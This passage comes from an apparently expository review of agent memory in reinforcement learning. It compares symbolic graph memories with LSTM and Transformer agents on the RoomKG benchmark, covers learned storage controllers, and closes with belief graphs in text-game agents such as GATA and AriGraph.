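Few of the observed facts answer a question directly. Kim and colleagues logged a test episode in which an agent observed 560 triples. Of these, 400 described the layout, 100 gave the agent's own location, and only 60 gave the location of an object or person, an average of fewer than two for each of the 36 objects and people.

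Training and test episodes use the same house, the same schedules and the same pool of questions. Only the order of the questions differs.

### Answering and forgetting by rule

The plain-graph agent stores bare triples, with no record of when or how often it saw each fact. If the memory contains two locations for Sarah, the agent picks one at random. When the memory is full, it evicts a random entry. To explore, it builds a map from its stored layout facts and uses breadth-first search to find the nearest room it has not visited.

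The annotated-graph agent stores each observation as a separate entry, even if it already holds the same triple. An entry added at step t starts with its time added and time last used both set to t, and its recall count set to zero. When the agent uses an entry to answer a question, or a layout entry to plan a route, the program updates the entry's time last used and adds one to its recall count. If the person the question is about is in the room, the agent answers from what it sees and doesn't change the annotations.

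In the earlier example of Sarah and the floor lamp, three entries fill the memory at step 12:

| Entry | Added | Last used | Times recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (sarah, at_location, living) | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| (sarah, at_location, kitchen) | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| (floorlamp, at_location, attic) | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Three rules are available for answering a question about Sarah, and three for making room for a new observation:

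| Rule | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most recently added | Matching entry with the latest time added | Answers "kitchen" |
| Most recently used | Matching entry with the latest time last used | Answers "living room" |
| Most frequently used | Matching entry with the highest recall count | Answers "living room" |
| First in, first out | Entry with the earliest time added | Evicts the floor lamp |
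| Least recently used | Entry with the earliest time last used | Evicts the floor lamp |
| Least frequently used | Entry with the lowest recall count | Evicts Sarah in the kitchen |

Many entries tie for the lowest recall count because the agent never recalls most of them. The least-frequently-used rule breaks these ties by evicting the entry that has gone unused for longest or, if entries are still tied, the one added first. In practice, it keeps facts that have already proved useful and evicts the oldest of the rest.

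The most-recently-used and most-frequently-used answering rules can make an error more persistent. If the agent answers "living room" at step 12, that entry now has a count of six and was last used at step 12, so it will beat the kitchen entry by a wider margin next time. A new sighting of Sarah at step 15 would correct the error under the most-recently-used rule, but not under the most-frequently-used rule, because the new entry starts with a count of zero. The agent would then keep answering "living room" until it evicted that entry or happened to be in the same room as Sarah. The error has little time to do harm in RoomKG, where an episode has fewer than three questions per object or person on average, but it would matter more to an agent that kept its memory for months.

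The third rule is for exploration. When several entries conflict about what lies north of the library, for example, the agent uses one of the same three rankings to decide which to use, and then walks towards the room it has visited least. Three rules for each of the three jobs give 27 rule sets. For each value of K, Kim and colleagues chose the set with the best training score and reported its test score.

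### Learning everything from the reward

At each step, the two neural agents use the queue of recent triples described earlier to choose one of 245 answer-move pairs. A mask rules out answers that name a room the agent has not yet observed.

Q-learning trains the whole network from the rewards for correct answers. Nobody tells the network how the rooms connect, that a later sighting should outweigh an earlier one, or that exploring will help it answer later questions. Kim and colleagues trained each architecture for 200 episodes at two sizes, ranging from 11,573 to 68,085 trainable parameters. They repeated each run with five random seeds and kept the version of each network that did best in validation.

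### Scores from 0 to 512 entries

With K = 0, the graph agents can answer only when the object or person asked about is in the same room, which is true of at most two of the 100 questions. An agent that could see the whole house would get all 100 right. The table shows test scores at three larger capacities. The neural agents' scores for 128 and 512 entries come from two other papers by Kim and colleagues, one for each capacity.

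| K | Annotated graph: worst rule set | Median | Best rule set | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.80 | 9.68 | 15.52 | 14.20 or less | 14.20 or less |
| 128 | 23.80 | 30.56 | 33.20 | 11.80 | 7.60 |
| 512 | 45.28 | 45.72 | 46.52 | 11.40 | 9.40 |

From K = 0 to K = 16, the neural agents outperform the graph agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to guessing shaped by reward. But if training has improved the guesses, the network must have stored some information in its weights. For example, the bed is in the same room in every episode, so a network can learn its location and answer correctly with an empty queue. The graph agents start every episode with no stored information. They also explore badly with so little memory, because they use it to look up where they have been, and 16 entries cover only about three steps.

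The neural agents gain little from a longer queue. Between K = 2 and K = 512, the strongest one improves by about three points on the training questions, and none improves by more than 0.6 points on the test. The annotated graph passes the best neural test score at K = 32, and the plain graph passes it at K = 64. On the training questions, where the neural agents do better, the annotated graph needs 64 entries to pass them and the plain graph needs 128.

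The choice of rules matters most when memory is scarce. At K = 32, the best rule set scored twice as high as the worst, while at K = 512 all 27 scored within 1.3 points of each other. Even an agent that picked its rules at random did well at K = 512, scoring 46.28 in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The chosen set included least-frequently-used eviction at eight of the ten capacities, though at K = 512 the choice of eviction rule made no difference. The best rules for answering and exploring changed from one capacity to the next without a clear pattern.

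At K = 512, the plain graph scores 42.08 on the test and the annotated graph scores 45.64, with standard deviations of about one point. The annotated graph leads at every capacity from 32 up, even though repeated sightings fill it, while the plain graph discards nothing at K = 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from the annotations rather than from a bigger store.

That conclusion holds only for the comparison between the two graph agents at the same K. Increasing the number of entries from 32 to 512 raised the annotated agent's median score by 36 points. Leaving out annotations lowered the score by less than four points at the top of that range, probably because an agent with fewer than two sightings per object or person seldom has to choose between conflicting ones. Differences in exploration may also explain part of that drop. The plain-graph agent heads for rooms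 it has never visited, while the annotated-graph agent heads for the least-visited room and so still has a sensible destination after visiting every room.

### From "fourfold" to "more than three times"

In a February 2026 preprint, Kim and colleagues reported that the annotated graph was roughly four times as accurate as the neural agents on the test, scoring 46.52 against 11.2. They wrote that they chose the rule set by its training score, but the revised paper shows that 46.52 is the score of the rule set that did best on the test. The rule set with the best training score got 45.64 on the test.

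This correction alone would have left the ratio at about 4.1. Most of the change came from the best neural score, which rose from 11.2 to 14.20 and brought the ratio down to 3.2. The revised paper therefore claims a more than threefold advantage on the test and a more than twofold advantage on the training questions (44.48 against 18.60). The test comparison is generous to the neural agents, since 14.20 is the highest test score any of them reached at any capacity.

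The revision followed peer review at the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence, where an anonymous reviewer called the comparison between symbolic and neural agents "substantially confounded". The graph agents have a hand-designed way of exploring and explicit operations for looking up facts, while the neural agents have to learn to move and answer as a single choice. The neural agents also received no explicit times or usage counts to match the annotations. The reviewer asked for a neural agent with information about time, and for reference scores to make the results easier to interpret.

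The reviewer also warned against treating the number of rooms an agent visits as a measure of its memory. Both graph agents reach all 49 rooms, at steps 70 and 74. The LSTM agent stops finding new rooms at around step 30 and the Transformer agent at around step 50. By step 30 an agent can have entered at most 31 rooms, and whatever kind of memory it has, it cannot know who is in the others. The mask makes this worse by stopping the agent from guessing a room it has not observed.

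In the cover letter for their resubmission, Kim and colleagues reported 200 more training runs with neural agents whose queue entries include their arrival step. They also rechecked the comparative claims about their results and corrected those that did not hold.

The timestamps made little difference. Averaged over all capacities, they raised the LSTM's training score by 1.2 points and lowered its test score by 0.8. They raised the Transformer's training score by 0.8 and lowered its test score by 0.3. These changes are all smaller than the variation between random seeds. The added input was at most 2.5% of the network's size, so the agents with and without it are otherwise well matched.

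Kim and colleagues infer that the ability to query and maintain the annotations, rather than access to information about time, explains the gap between the two families. The experiment supports ruling out access to information about time, but it does not establish the other explanation, because the graph agents still have their programmed exploration and separate decisions, either of which could explain much of the gap. The neural agents also lacked usage counts and times of last use. Kim and colleagues reasonably reply that these record an agent's own retrievals, so supplying them would amount to giving the neural agent the graph agent's memory.

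They also defend leaving out programmed search, arguing that the benchmark is partly meant to measure how agents cope without it. That is a fair reason to compare complete agents, but the scores then cannot show how much the form of the memory contributed.

Two further experiments would help to separate the causes. One would let the programmed search steer an LSTM agent around the house, so that the network only had to choose among 49 answers. The other would move a graph agent along the LSTM agent's route and test how well its rules answered from the same observations. The revised paper includes neither. There is some evidence that combining decisions lowers performance. When Kim and colleagues merged a learned controller's three separate choices into one choice among 27 options, its training score fell from 46.72 to 42.28. The neural agents choose among nine times as many options.

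### Both families keep a list of facts

The neural agents also store triples, so the comparison is not between latent and symbolic memory. Someone could print out their queue at any step and read, for example, that Sarah was in the kitchen. The network turns each triple into a vector to process it, then starts again from the queue at the next step. In the terms used earlier, the stored content is readable but the decision is not traceable, because nobody can follow the calculation from the queue to an answer.

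The only latent memory that lasts from one step to the next is in the network's weights, so the experiment mainly compares two ways of using similar records. In one, a programmer decides how to search, look up and forget, while in the other a network learns this from rewards. An agent like Hausknecht and Stone's, which carries a hidden state forward while it plays, would have tested latent storage more directly.

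The records are not identical, because the queue always drops its oldest entry, however useful, while the annotated graph can keep an old fact that the agent often needs. This difference almost disappears at K = 512, when both can hold nearly everything the agent has observed, yet the gap in scores is widest there. If the graph's main advantage were its ability to keep the right facts, the gap would be expected to narrow as capacity grew.

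The neural agents had little opportunity to learn. Training lasted 20,000 steps (200 episodes of 100 steps each). In the schedule that Kim and colleagues describe, the share of random actions falls steadily from 100% to 1% over the first half of training, which makes about 5,000 random actions. A random answer is right about one time in 49, so random exploration produces only about a hundred correct answers, or roughly three for each object or person. The network also has to learn a separate value for each right answer combined with each of the five moves. The LSTM that Graves and colleagues trained on associative recall, a much simpler lookup task, had still not mastered it after a million sequences.

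Kim and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that longer queues probably need more training, and that giving every capacity the same 200 episodes is likely one reason extra capacity helped so little. Training one neural configuration took between one and ten hours on an ordinary processor, so a run ten times as long would have been feasible. Without such a run, the low scores are better evidence of how quickly these networks learn than of how well they could eventually use their memory. The graph agents still have a practical advantage because they need no training, provided that someone knows the task well enough to write the rules.

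### Is the gap to 100 irreducible?

The best graph agent scores about 46 out of 100, so it gets more than half of the questions wrong. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between this score and 100 to partial observability and call it "irreducible". They argue that even an agent that keeps every observation has to revisit rooms, because its facts about people become outdated between visits. As evidence, they report that doubling the memory capacity to 1,024 entries, enough to keep everything, did not change the score of the chosen rule set.

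This shows that more storage would not help an agent with these rules. A different agent might still do better with the same view of the house. For a rough estimate of how much better, suppose nothing moved and an agent entered a new room at every step. It would have seen, on average, half of the rooms during the first 49 questions and all of them after that, so it could answer about 76 of the 100. An agent new to the house therefore has to lose about 24 points because it needs time to see every room. If it took 70 steps to do so, as the annotated-graph agent does, it could answer only about 65 questions.

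Most of the remaining loss probably comes from people the agent never saw, rather than from stale facts. At the end of the episode that Kim and colleagues illustrate, the annotated-graph agent had entries for 16 of the 18 fixed objects but only six of the 18 people. If the questions are spread evenly, the 12 missing people account for about 33 questions per episode, well over half of those it gets wrong. Since keeping every observation did not raise the score, the agent had probably never seen most of these people. It always heads for the least-visited room, regardless of the questions. Searching for people it had not yet found might recover some of those points, and so might rules that used Sarah's absence as evidence or predicted her next move from her earlier ones.

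The memory required shrinks much further if an agent can remember anything from one episode to the next. As calculated earlier, a complete timetable of the house would fit into about 2,000 of a network's weights. An agent that learned only the 18 fixed locations could answer about half of the questions, slightly more than the graph agents do. For the neural agents as built, the mask would remove some of this gain, because it stops them from naming a room before they have observed it.

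A graph agent could exploit the timetable too. The house has 4,900 combinations of room and step, and 200 training episodes allow 20,000 observations. An agent that kept its memory between episodes could store most of the timetable as plain facts, except for the opening steps in rooms too far away to reach in time. It could then look up nearly every answer, and anyone could read the stored facts. The graph agents score 46 partly because the experiment wipes their memory at the start of each episode. The neural agents keep their weights between episodes, so only they could learn the timetable, but they mostly failed to do so.

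This also limits what the test questions can show about generalisation. Changing the order of the questions exposes a network that has memorised Sarah's location at step 12 as the answer to the twelfth question, but not one that has memorised where the bed is. If every episode used a new house, neither kind of memorisation would help, and each agent would have to rely on what it had seen since the episode began. RoomKG can already generate such houses, since its grid, walls, objects and movements are all adjustable.

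## Experiments with learned control of a symbolic memory

The graph agents in RoomKG store every fact they see and apply the same rules throughout. An agent could instead learn from its rewards what to store or which rule to apply, while the facts stay readable. In experiments so far, learned control has raised scores considerably when memory was too small to hold what the agent saw, but very little when memory could hold nearly all of it.

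### Learning what to write down

One way to learn control is to give the agent extra actions that change its memory. At each step, the agent chooses both a move and a change to its memory, and it learns both from reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, investigated why earlier attempts had worked poorly. Several of those attempts gave the agent a few bits it could set freely.

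In one test, an agent has to reach a cookie while an invisible force pulls it down. Pressing a button turns the force off. The agent cannot see whether the force is on, so it needs to remember whether it has pressed the button, which takes only one bit. Q-learning still did not learn to use the bit reliably. The agent can write "force off" without having pressed the button, and its memory is then the same as if it had pressed it.

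A smaller example shows how this causes errors in Q-learning. An agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1. Every observation looks the same, and the memory holds the last action the agent chose to save. Suppose the agent has learned the right sequence, so that a memory containing "2" is worth 1, because the agent then takes action 3 and earns the reward. If the agent starts with action 2 and saves it, it reaches the same memory state. Q-learning therefore values that first move at γ, although it leads to no reward. The correct first move is one step further from the reward, so its value is γ². With γ = 0.95, the wrong move has the higher value, 0.95 against 0.90. The agent switches to it, earns nothing, and later switches back.

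Toro Icarte and colleagues reduced the problem by restricting what the agent can write. Their memory is a short queue of past observations, and the agent decides only whether to add the current one, so it can omit observations but cannot record one that never happened. A second version, used in the example above, also saves the agent's action. As that example shows, the restriction doesn't remove every false shortcut, but bits the agent can set freely create more of them. Longer queues also helped, as did learning methods that look further ahead before updating an estimate. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that with memories made of bits, learning can settle on an inferior policy even with exact value estimates and enough memory for the best policy.

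In two tasks set in rooms joined by a hallway, agents with a queue of six observations learned to solve the task, while an LSTM agent did no better than chance. In two other grid worlds, a queue of three observations worked in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended in poor policies. Training on ordinary processors was also 1.06 to 9.85 times as fast with the simpler queue as with the LSTM. A memory limited to real observations was therefore easier to read than free bits and easier to learn with.

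Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, added a reward for the contents of the memory itself. The agent again chooses whether to push or skip each observation, and at every step it receives

β · [Σ (1 − P(o)) − c],

where the sum runs over the stored observations o, P(o) is how often the agent has met each one, c is the number of places and β sets the size of the effect. The amount is never positive. It is −β · c for an empty memory and close to zero for one full of rare observations. Demir reasoned that when most places look alike, the rare observations are the ones that tell an agent where it is.

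In one maze, the first two observations of an episode reveal which turns to take later. An agent with two memory slots earned an average reward of 9.86, close to the maximum, and discarded the first clue after making the turn. Two LSTM agents failed to learn the maze, but their settings were mostly a software library's defaults. The agent learned more slowly without the extra reward for rare observations. But rarity is only a rough guide to usefulness. In a house like RoomKG's, a wall seen once would earn the same reward as a person seen once.

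### Episodes, general knowledge or nothing

An agent with a symbolic memory can have more choices than whether to store a fact. *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems* (Kim, Cochez and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with handwritten rules and two long-term stores. The episodic store holds dated facts about individuals, such as where Bob's laptop was at step 42. The semantic store holds general facts, such as that laptops are usually on desks, with a count of how often the agent has recorded each one.

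A year later, in *A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems*, Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2023) let a network make the storage decision. The simulation has 64 people, 16 types of object and 28 places to put them. People put an object in its usual place about half the time. At each of 128 steps, the agent sees where one person's object is and answers a question about an object it has seen before. An LSTM-based network reads the stores and sends each fact to the episodic store, the semantic store or neither. The agent still looks up answers by a fixed rule, using the newest matching episode, or the strongest general fact if there is none.

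The table gives average test scores out of 128 by total capacity. The learned agents divide their capacity equally between the two stores.

| Control | 8 entries | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to episodic | 35.0 | 56.8 | 90.6 | 128.0 |
| Everything to semantic | 61.6 | 84.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Random choice | 39.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 82.6 |
| Learned, both stores empty at first | 60.4 | 85.3 | 109.1 | 117.9 |
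| Learned, semantic store prefilled | 59.2 | 86.8 | 116.5 | 123.8 |

Learning made a clear difference at a capacity of 32 entries. The network that started with empty stores learned to send usual locations to the semantic store and surprising ones to the episodic store. The other network started with correct general facts from ConceptNet, a public collection of commonsense knowledge. It never added to these facts, dropped observations that matched them, and used its episodic store for the exceptions.

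Because the stores were readable, Kim and colleagues could see part of the reason for the difference between 109 and 116. The network without prior knowledge had recorded that trains belong in the kitchen, although in this simulation they are usually in the zoo.

With 16 memory entries or fewer, the learned agents did about as well as the rule that sends everything to the semantic store. With 64, they did worse than the rule that stores every episode. There are 64 people, so 64 episodic entries can hold the latest sighting of each, and an agent following this rule gets every answer right. The learned agents could not do the same because half of their entries were reserved for general facts. Learned control therefore helped most at a medium capacity, where neither fixed rule was good enough alone.

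The best fixed rule also depends on the environment. In the 2022 experiments by Kim and colleagues, ten people seldom moved their objects, and storing only episodes worked best when memory was small. The later result was the opposite. A designer who doesn't know which rule suits the environment therefore has a reason to let the agent learn one.

### A keep value and a drop value for every fact

The transfer controller for RoomKG decides separately whether each of the five or six triples that the agent sees at a step enters long-term memory. Kim and colleagues apply the same small network to each triple, however many there are. A joint decision about six triples would have 2⁶ = 64 options, and that number would change whenever the agent saw more or fewer triples. Fixed rules handle answering, exploring and forgetting, so that differences in score come from what enters long-term memory.

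The best version uses a graph convolutional network, the simplest of the graph networks described earlier. Each entity v starts with a learned vector g_v of 16 numbers, which the network updates in two rounds:

g_v ← σ(Σ W · g_u),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u, W is a table of learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. For the triple (sarah, at_location, kitchen), the program joins the final vectors of Sarah and the kitchen, and a further small network turns them into two numbers, the value of keeping the fact and the value of dropping it. The agent takes the higher. The whole controller has 8,339 parameters.

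This calculation doesn't use the relation, but that matters little in RoomKG because the two entities nearly always determine the relation. For example, a relation between a person and a room is the person's location, and one between two rooms is a link on the map.

Training uses Q-learning. To judge the decision to keep Sarah's location, the program needs the value of the next decision about the same fact, but the next step brings different facts, so the program pairs each fact with a random one from that step. The estimate for Sarah's location may therefore be updated with the value of a decision about a wall. All the decisions at one step also share the same reward. Kim and colleagues describe the method as practical rather than theoretically complete. It relies on these mismatches averaging out over many samples.

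They tested it with K = 128, using five random seeds for each agent:

| How facts enter long-term memory | Test score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for each fact, from the new facts only | 38.92 | 3.09 |
| Learned for each fact, from the new facts and long-term memory | 35.08 | 3.04 |
| Rule: keep a triple only if it is not already stored | 31.96 | 1.26 |
| Rule: keep everything | 29.68 | 2.32 |
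| Keep each fact with probability one half | 22.44 | 3.57 |
| Learned once for all facts at a step, from all memory | 19.44 | 10.51 |
| Learned for each fact, network also given annotations | 13.76 | 3.03 |
| Learned for each fact, network also given relation types | 13.60 | 3.13 |
| End-to-end Transformer | 11.80 | 3.19 |
| Learned once for all facts at a step, from the new facts only | 9.08 | 3.65 |
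| End-to-end LSTM | 7.60 | 2.33 |

The best learned controller scored 6.96 points higher than the best fixed rule. This is more than twice the larger of the two standard deviations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The controller also had the highest training score, so Kim and colleagues would have picked the same version without looking at the test scores. It beat the Transformer by about 27 points, but that comparison has all the problems of the earlier one between graph and neural agents.

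The transfer experiments could have used a stronger fixed baseline. They used only one of the RoomKG benchmark's 27 sets of rules for answering, exploring and forgetting. The best of these sets scored 33.20 on the test at this capacity while storing everything. Combining a better set with the rule against storing duplicates might have narrowed the gap further.

Making one decision for all the facts at a step worked badly, which is unsurprising, since an agent that can only keep or drop a whole observation cannot remember Sarah without also storing the four map links around her. Showing the network its long-term memory seems to have hurt performance too, though the difference of 3.84 points is not much larger than the standard deviations.

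The networks that also received relation types or annotations scored only about 13.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that richer encoding does not automatically increase reward. But these networks did far worse than tossing a coin for each fact, which scored 22.44. A network can learn to ignore useless information, so the low scores suggest that training failed, not merely that the extra information was useless. The networks might, for example, have learned to drop facts that the agent needs to find its way. The same two kinds of network trained without trouble in the rule-picking experiments described below.

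### 560 decisions in one episode

Kim and colleagues logged every decision that the best controller made in a test episode. It kept 224 facts and dropped 336:

| Kind of fact | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own location | 98 | 2 |
| Location of an object or person | 58 | 2 |
| Map link to a room or wall | 68 | 332 |

For example, when the agent saw the table in the studio at step 26, the controller kept the table's location and the agent's own and dropped the four links around the studio. It did the same at step 62 with William in the living room. But at step 8 it kept John's location and every link around the playroom.

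According to Kim and colleagues, the agent needs a record of its own locations to work out where it is and which rooms it has yet to explore. They suggest that the map links matter less because the walls keep changing. Both explanations are plausible, but neither was tested. The second pattern could also be due to volume, since map links make up most of what the agent sees and would quickly crowd out everything else.

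They also describe the controller as keeping facts relevant to the questions, but this cannot be confirmed from the log. All 60 object and person locations in it concern things that appear somewhere in the test questions, so there are no irrelevant locations for comparison. The controller may have learned to keep any fact that places an object or person in a room.

A readable log makes it easy to guess at a simpler rule. "Keep every location and drop every map link" agrees with 488 of the controller's 560 decisions, or 87%. This rule might not score as well, because the agent plans its routes from stored links and the 68 that the controller kept may be the important ones. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the controller with such a rule. If the rule did score about as well, a line of code that anyone can check could replace the network.

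### Picking among named rules

Kim and colleagues use the term "meta-policy" for the controller that picks rules for answering, exploring and forgetting. This controller stores everything the agent sees and makes no decisions about individual facts.

A graph network turns the whole memory into vectors. Three separate parts of the controller, one for each job, then use learned attention to weight these vectors and combine them into their own summaries. The part that handles answering also receives the question. Each part scores its three rules, and the agent uses the rule with the highest score. In the example of Sarah and the floor lamp, the network can select "most recently added" or "most frequently used", but it cannot select a room directly.

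Kim and colleagues tested this controller with K = 512. Standard deviations over five seeds are in parentheses:

| How the agent gets its rules | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, network given relation types and annotations | 46.72 (0.89) | 47.28 (0.98) |
| Learned, network given relation types | 47.08 (0.30) | 47.00 (1.67) |
| Learned, network given links only | 46.92 (0.41) | 46.04 (1.44) |
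| Picked at random | 43.36 (0.83) | 46.28 (1.46) |
| Combined by a form of voting, without learning | 43.08 (1.40) | 46.28 (0.89) |
| One fixed set | 44.48 (1.23) | 45.64 (1.21) |

On the test, the best learned controller answered one more question in 100 correctly than an agent that picked its rules at random. That gap is about one standard deviation. With five runs of each, a rough 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to 2.9 points, so the results are compatible with no benefit. The three learned versions scored too close together to rank, and the one that did best on the test did worst in training.

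The learned controllers had a clearer lead over the random picker on the training questions, at more than three points. Some of what they learned may therefore be specific to the order of those questions.

These results support only a modest version of Kim and colleagues' conclusion that adaptivity and inspectability need not be traded off here. The learned controller's rules and facts remained open to inspection, and it scored at least as well as the alternatives tested. But choosing at random worked nearly as well, so the results are weak evidence that adapting helped. They also do not rule out that a less inspectable controller would have scored higher. Testing that would require a network that had the same store and programmed search but could directly choose an answer or an entry to evict.

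Kim and colleagues also trace how the scores changed during a test episode. Early on, the controller favoured answering with the most recently used fact, and later with the most recently added one. They consider this a sensible adaptation, because recently used facts are likely to stay relevant at first, while the newest observation matters more as the episode goes on.

A new sighting of Sarah starts with both times set to the current step, so both rules choose it, and using it only makes its last-used time more recent. The rules can disagree only after the most-frequently-used rule has chosen an older entry, as must have happened in the example where the living-room fact was last used at step 11. Until then, switching between the two rules doesn't change any answer. A preference for one rule can therefore look meaningful in a trace even when it has no effect, so anyone inspecting the trace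 should also check how often the rules disagree.

### Why a small memory leaves more to learn

The agent in RoomKG observes about 5.6 facts per step. If it stores them all, it fills a 128-place memory in about 23 steps and has to evict facts for the rest of the episode. A controller that stores 40% of them takes about 57 steps to fill the same memory. With 512 places, an agent that stores everything doesn't need to evict anything until about step 91, so a good forgetting rule can help only in the last few steps.

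The fixed rules' scores are consistent with this explanation. In the earlier comparison, all 27 sets scored almost the same at K = 512, so a controller that picks among them can improve the score only slightly.

The two sets of experiments use the same fixed set of rules, so their scores can be compared. An agent that follows these rules and stores everything scores 29.68 with a memory of 128 entries and 45.64 with 512. When it uses learned decisions about what to keep or drop, it scores 38.92 with 128 entries. Learning what to store therefore improves the score by nearly 60% as much as quadrupling the memory does.

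Still, one controller filters facts before they enter the store, while the other chooses how to use and remove stored facts. Kim and colleagues tested the first only at 128 entries and the second only at 512. Testing each controller at both capacities would show how much of the difference in benefit comes from limited memory and how much from the kind of decision.

Even with more memory, the agent fails to find most of the people in the house, and neither controller can write a new search strategy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a poor set of rules limits what a network can achieve by choosing among them.

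### What an inspector can see

An inspector can trace the rule-picking agent's answer back to the stored facts and the chosen rule, and can see how the controller scored the alternatives. For answering, each score estimates the chance that its rule will give the right answer, because the reward is 1 or 0 and later rewards do not count. The inspector can test these estimates by collecting all the decisions with a score near 0.6 and checking whether about 60% were correct. The scores for exploring and forgetting are harder to check because they estimate a discounted total of future correct answers.

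If the memory contains nothing about Sarah, a researcher can use the transfer controller's log to check whether the agent never saw her or saw her but did not store the fact. If evictions are also recorded, the researcher can check whether the agent stored the fact and later lost it. These failures need different remedies, and a researcher cannot tell them apart directly from an LSTM's wrong answer.

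The reason the network gave a fact or a rule its score remains hidden. For example, the log does not show why the controller kept the playroom's map links and dropped the studio's. Attention weights show which entries contributed most to a summary, but not how the summary led to a score. An inspector can change a date or remove a fact and see whether the score changes. This gives evidence about what the network responds to, but does not explain how the network computes the score.

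The best transfer controller is easier to study through its behaviour than the others, because its decisions depend only on the five or six facts the agent currently observes. One could run it on every arrangement likely to occur in each room and list which facts it keeps. That list would be a readable description of its behaviour, though its weights would be no easier to interpret.

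## Experiments where memory must be built from text or camera images

In RoomKG, observations arrive as triples, so an agent's stored facts may be out of date but always match what it saw. Most environments provide text or images instead. If a game prints "Sarah is rinsing a cup at the sink", a program must infer that Sarah is in the kitchen before the agent can store (sarah, at_location, kitchen). The program may miss the fact, record the wrong room, or fail to delete the older fact that places her in the living room. It may also record her as "Sarah" in one entry and "the woman" in another, so a search for Sarah finds only some of the sightings.

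These extraction errors can last because the agent later consults the stored fact instead of the original text. Suppose a program updates the memory correctly at 98% of steps and nothing repairs its mistakes. The chance that it has made no mistakes after 50 steps is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

A network that turns raw input straight into vectors does not have to extract discrete facts first, although it can still lose information. When readable memory does worse than latent memory on text or images, the reason may therefore be that discrete facts cannot express what the agent needs, or that the stored facts are wrong. Researchers can tell these apart by giving an agent correct facts and measuring how much its score improves.

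### A graph made of numbers

Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, ran such a test on cooking games made with TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command from a list. To win, it must find a recipe, collect the ingredients and prepare each one correctly. A single wrong preparation ends the game. The larger games have six locations and up to three ingredients. All test games were new to the agents.

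Their agent, GATA (graph aided transformer agent), keeps a "belief graph". This is a table with a number between −1 and 1 for each of 10 relations between each pair of 99 entities, or 98,010 numbers in all. Each number is meant to show how strongly the agent believes a fact, such as that the carrot is in the fridge. At each step, GATA computes

Δg_t = f(G_{t−1}, O_t, A_{t−1})

h_t = RNN(Δg_t, h_{t−1})

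G_t = d(h_t)

where O_t is the new text, A_{t−1} is the last action, f and d are learned networks, and RNN is a recurrent network. The whole graph G_t comes from h_t, a vector of only 64 numbers. GATA's memory is therefore latent, despite having a labelled cell for every possible fact.

Adhikari and colleagues first trained the part that updates the graph, without showing it any correct graphs. In one version it learned to reproduce the game's text from the graph, and in another it learned to distinguish the real text from text taken from elsewhere. They then froze this part and used Q-learning to train a second network to choose commands based on the graph, with or without the current text.

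This training does not force the cell for "carrot in fridge" to mean that the carrot is in the fridge, and Adhikari and colleagues did not expect the table to be interpretable. They trained a simple probe to predict the relations between two entities from the belief graph. The probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% from the state of an ordinary recurrent agent and 97% from a true graph.

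### Predicted graphs and true graphs

Two other versions of GATA use graphs that a person can read. In the first, a network reads the text and writes commands to add or delete triples. When the player walks from the backyard to the shed, for example, it should add the new location and delete the old one. The network learned from correct graphs of other games, but during play it has to extract facts from the text. The second version receives the game's true graph at every step, so it doesn't have to extract anything.

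The table shows how far each version's test score was above or below that of an agent that reads only the current text. Each figure is for the best-scoring training variant.

| Memory | Graph only | Graph and current text |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous belief graph | +20.2% | +24.2% |
| Discrete graph, predicted from text | −1.2% | +14.9% |
| Discrete graph, true | +81.6% | +54.6% |

Both discrete versions store the same kind of triples, so the large difference in their performance must come from what the graphs contain. Adhikari and colleagues believe the predicted graph suffers from errors that build up over a game and from rounding, since a network that is 60% sure of a fact must either record it or leave it out. They suspect the continuous graph recovers from mistakes more easily.

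The effect of adding the current text fits this explanation. It raised the agent's score with the predicted graph by 16 points, presumably because the agent could check some of its stored facts against the text. It lowered the score with the true graph, which had no errors to correct.

However, the true graph also includes things the player has not yet discovered, so the difference between the two discrete versions overstates how much extraction errors lower the score. TextWorld can produce a correct graph of only what the player has seen. Adhikari and colleagues used such graphs to train their extractor, but they report no agent that played with one, which would have isolated the effect of extraction errors. The closest available comparison is at the second difficulty level, where each game takes place in a single room and less is hidden. After training on 100 games, the agent with true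 graphs scored 95.0% at that level and the agent with predicted graphs scored 31.0%. Extraction errors probably account for a good part of that gap, although even in one room the player has to find the recipe.

There is weaker evidence that the continuous graph outperforms the predicted discrete one. With the current text included, the continuous version scored between 6.7% and 24.2% above the text-only agent depending on how its networks were initialised, and the discrete version between 5.2% below and 14.9% above. Averaged over four variants each, the continuous version gained about 16% and the discrete version about 7%. The two versions also learned from different training signals, so discreteness is not the only difference between them.

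### Graphs written by a language model

*AriGraph* (Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to turn the description at each step of a text game into triples. In a second prompt, GPT-4 receives the stored triples about the same objects and identifies which ones are out of date. It is instructed to keep an old triple whenever it is unsure, which protects useful facts but also keeps some outdated ones.

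AriGraph also stores the full text of every observation and links it to the triples extracted from it. To retrieve memories, the program finds the triples closest in meaning to a query and follows links from them to others. It then scores each past observation by

(n / N) · log₂ N,

where N is the number of triples extracted from that observation and n is how many of them the search found. An observation with eight triples, four of them found, scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. One with two triples, both found, scores 1. An observation with only one triple scores zero, because its text is unlikely to add anything to the triple.

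Anokhin and colleagues compared this graph memory with a full history of the game, a running summary, and several kinds of retrieval from stored text. All the agents used the same model to plan and choose actions. In one game, the player follows clues and keys through 12 rooms to a treasure. Only the agent with the graph found the treasure, in about 50 steps, and that agent also completed a version with 36 rooms. In a cooking game, every other agent failed on its first attempt.

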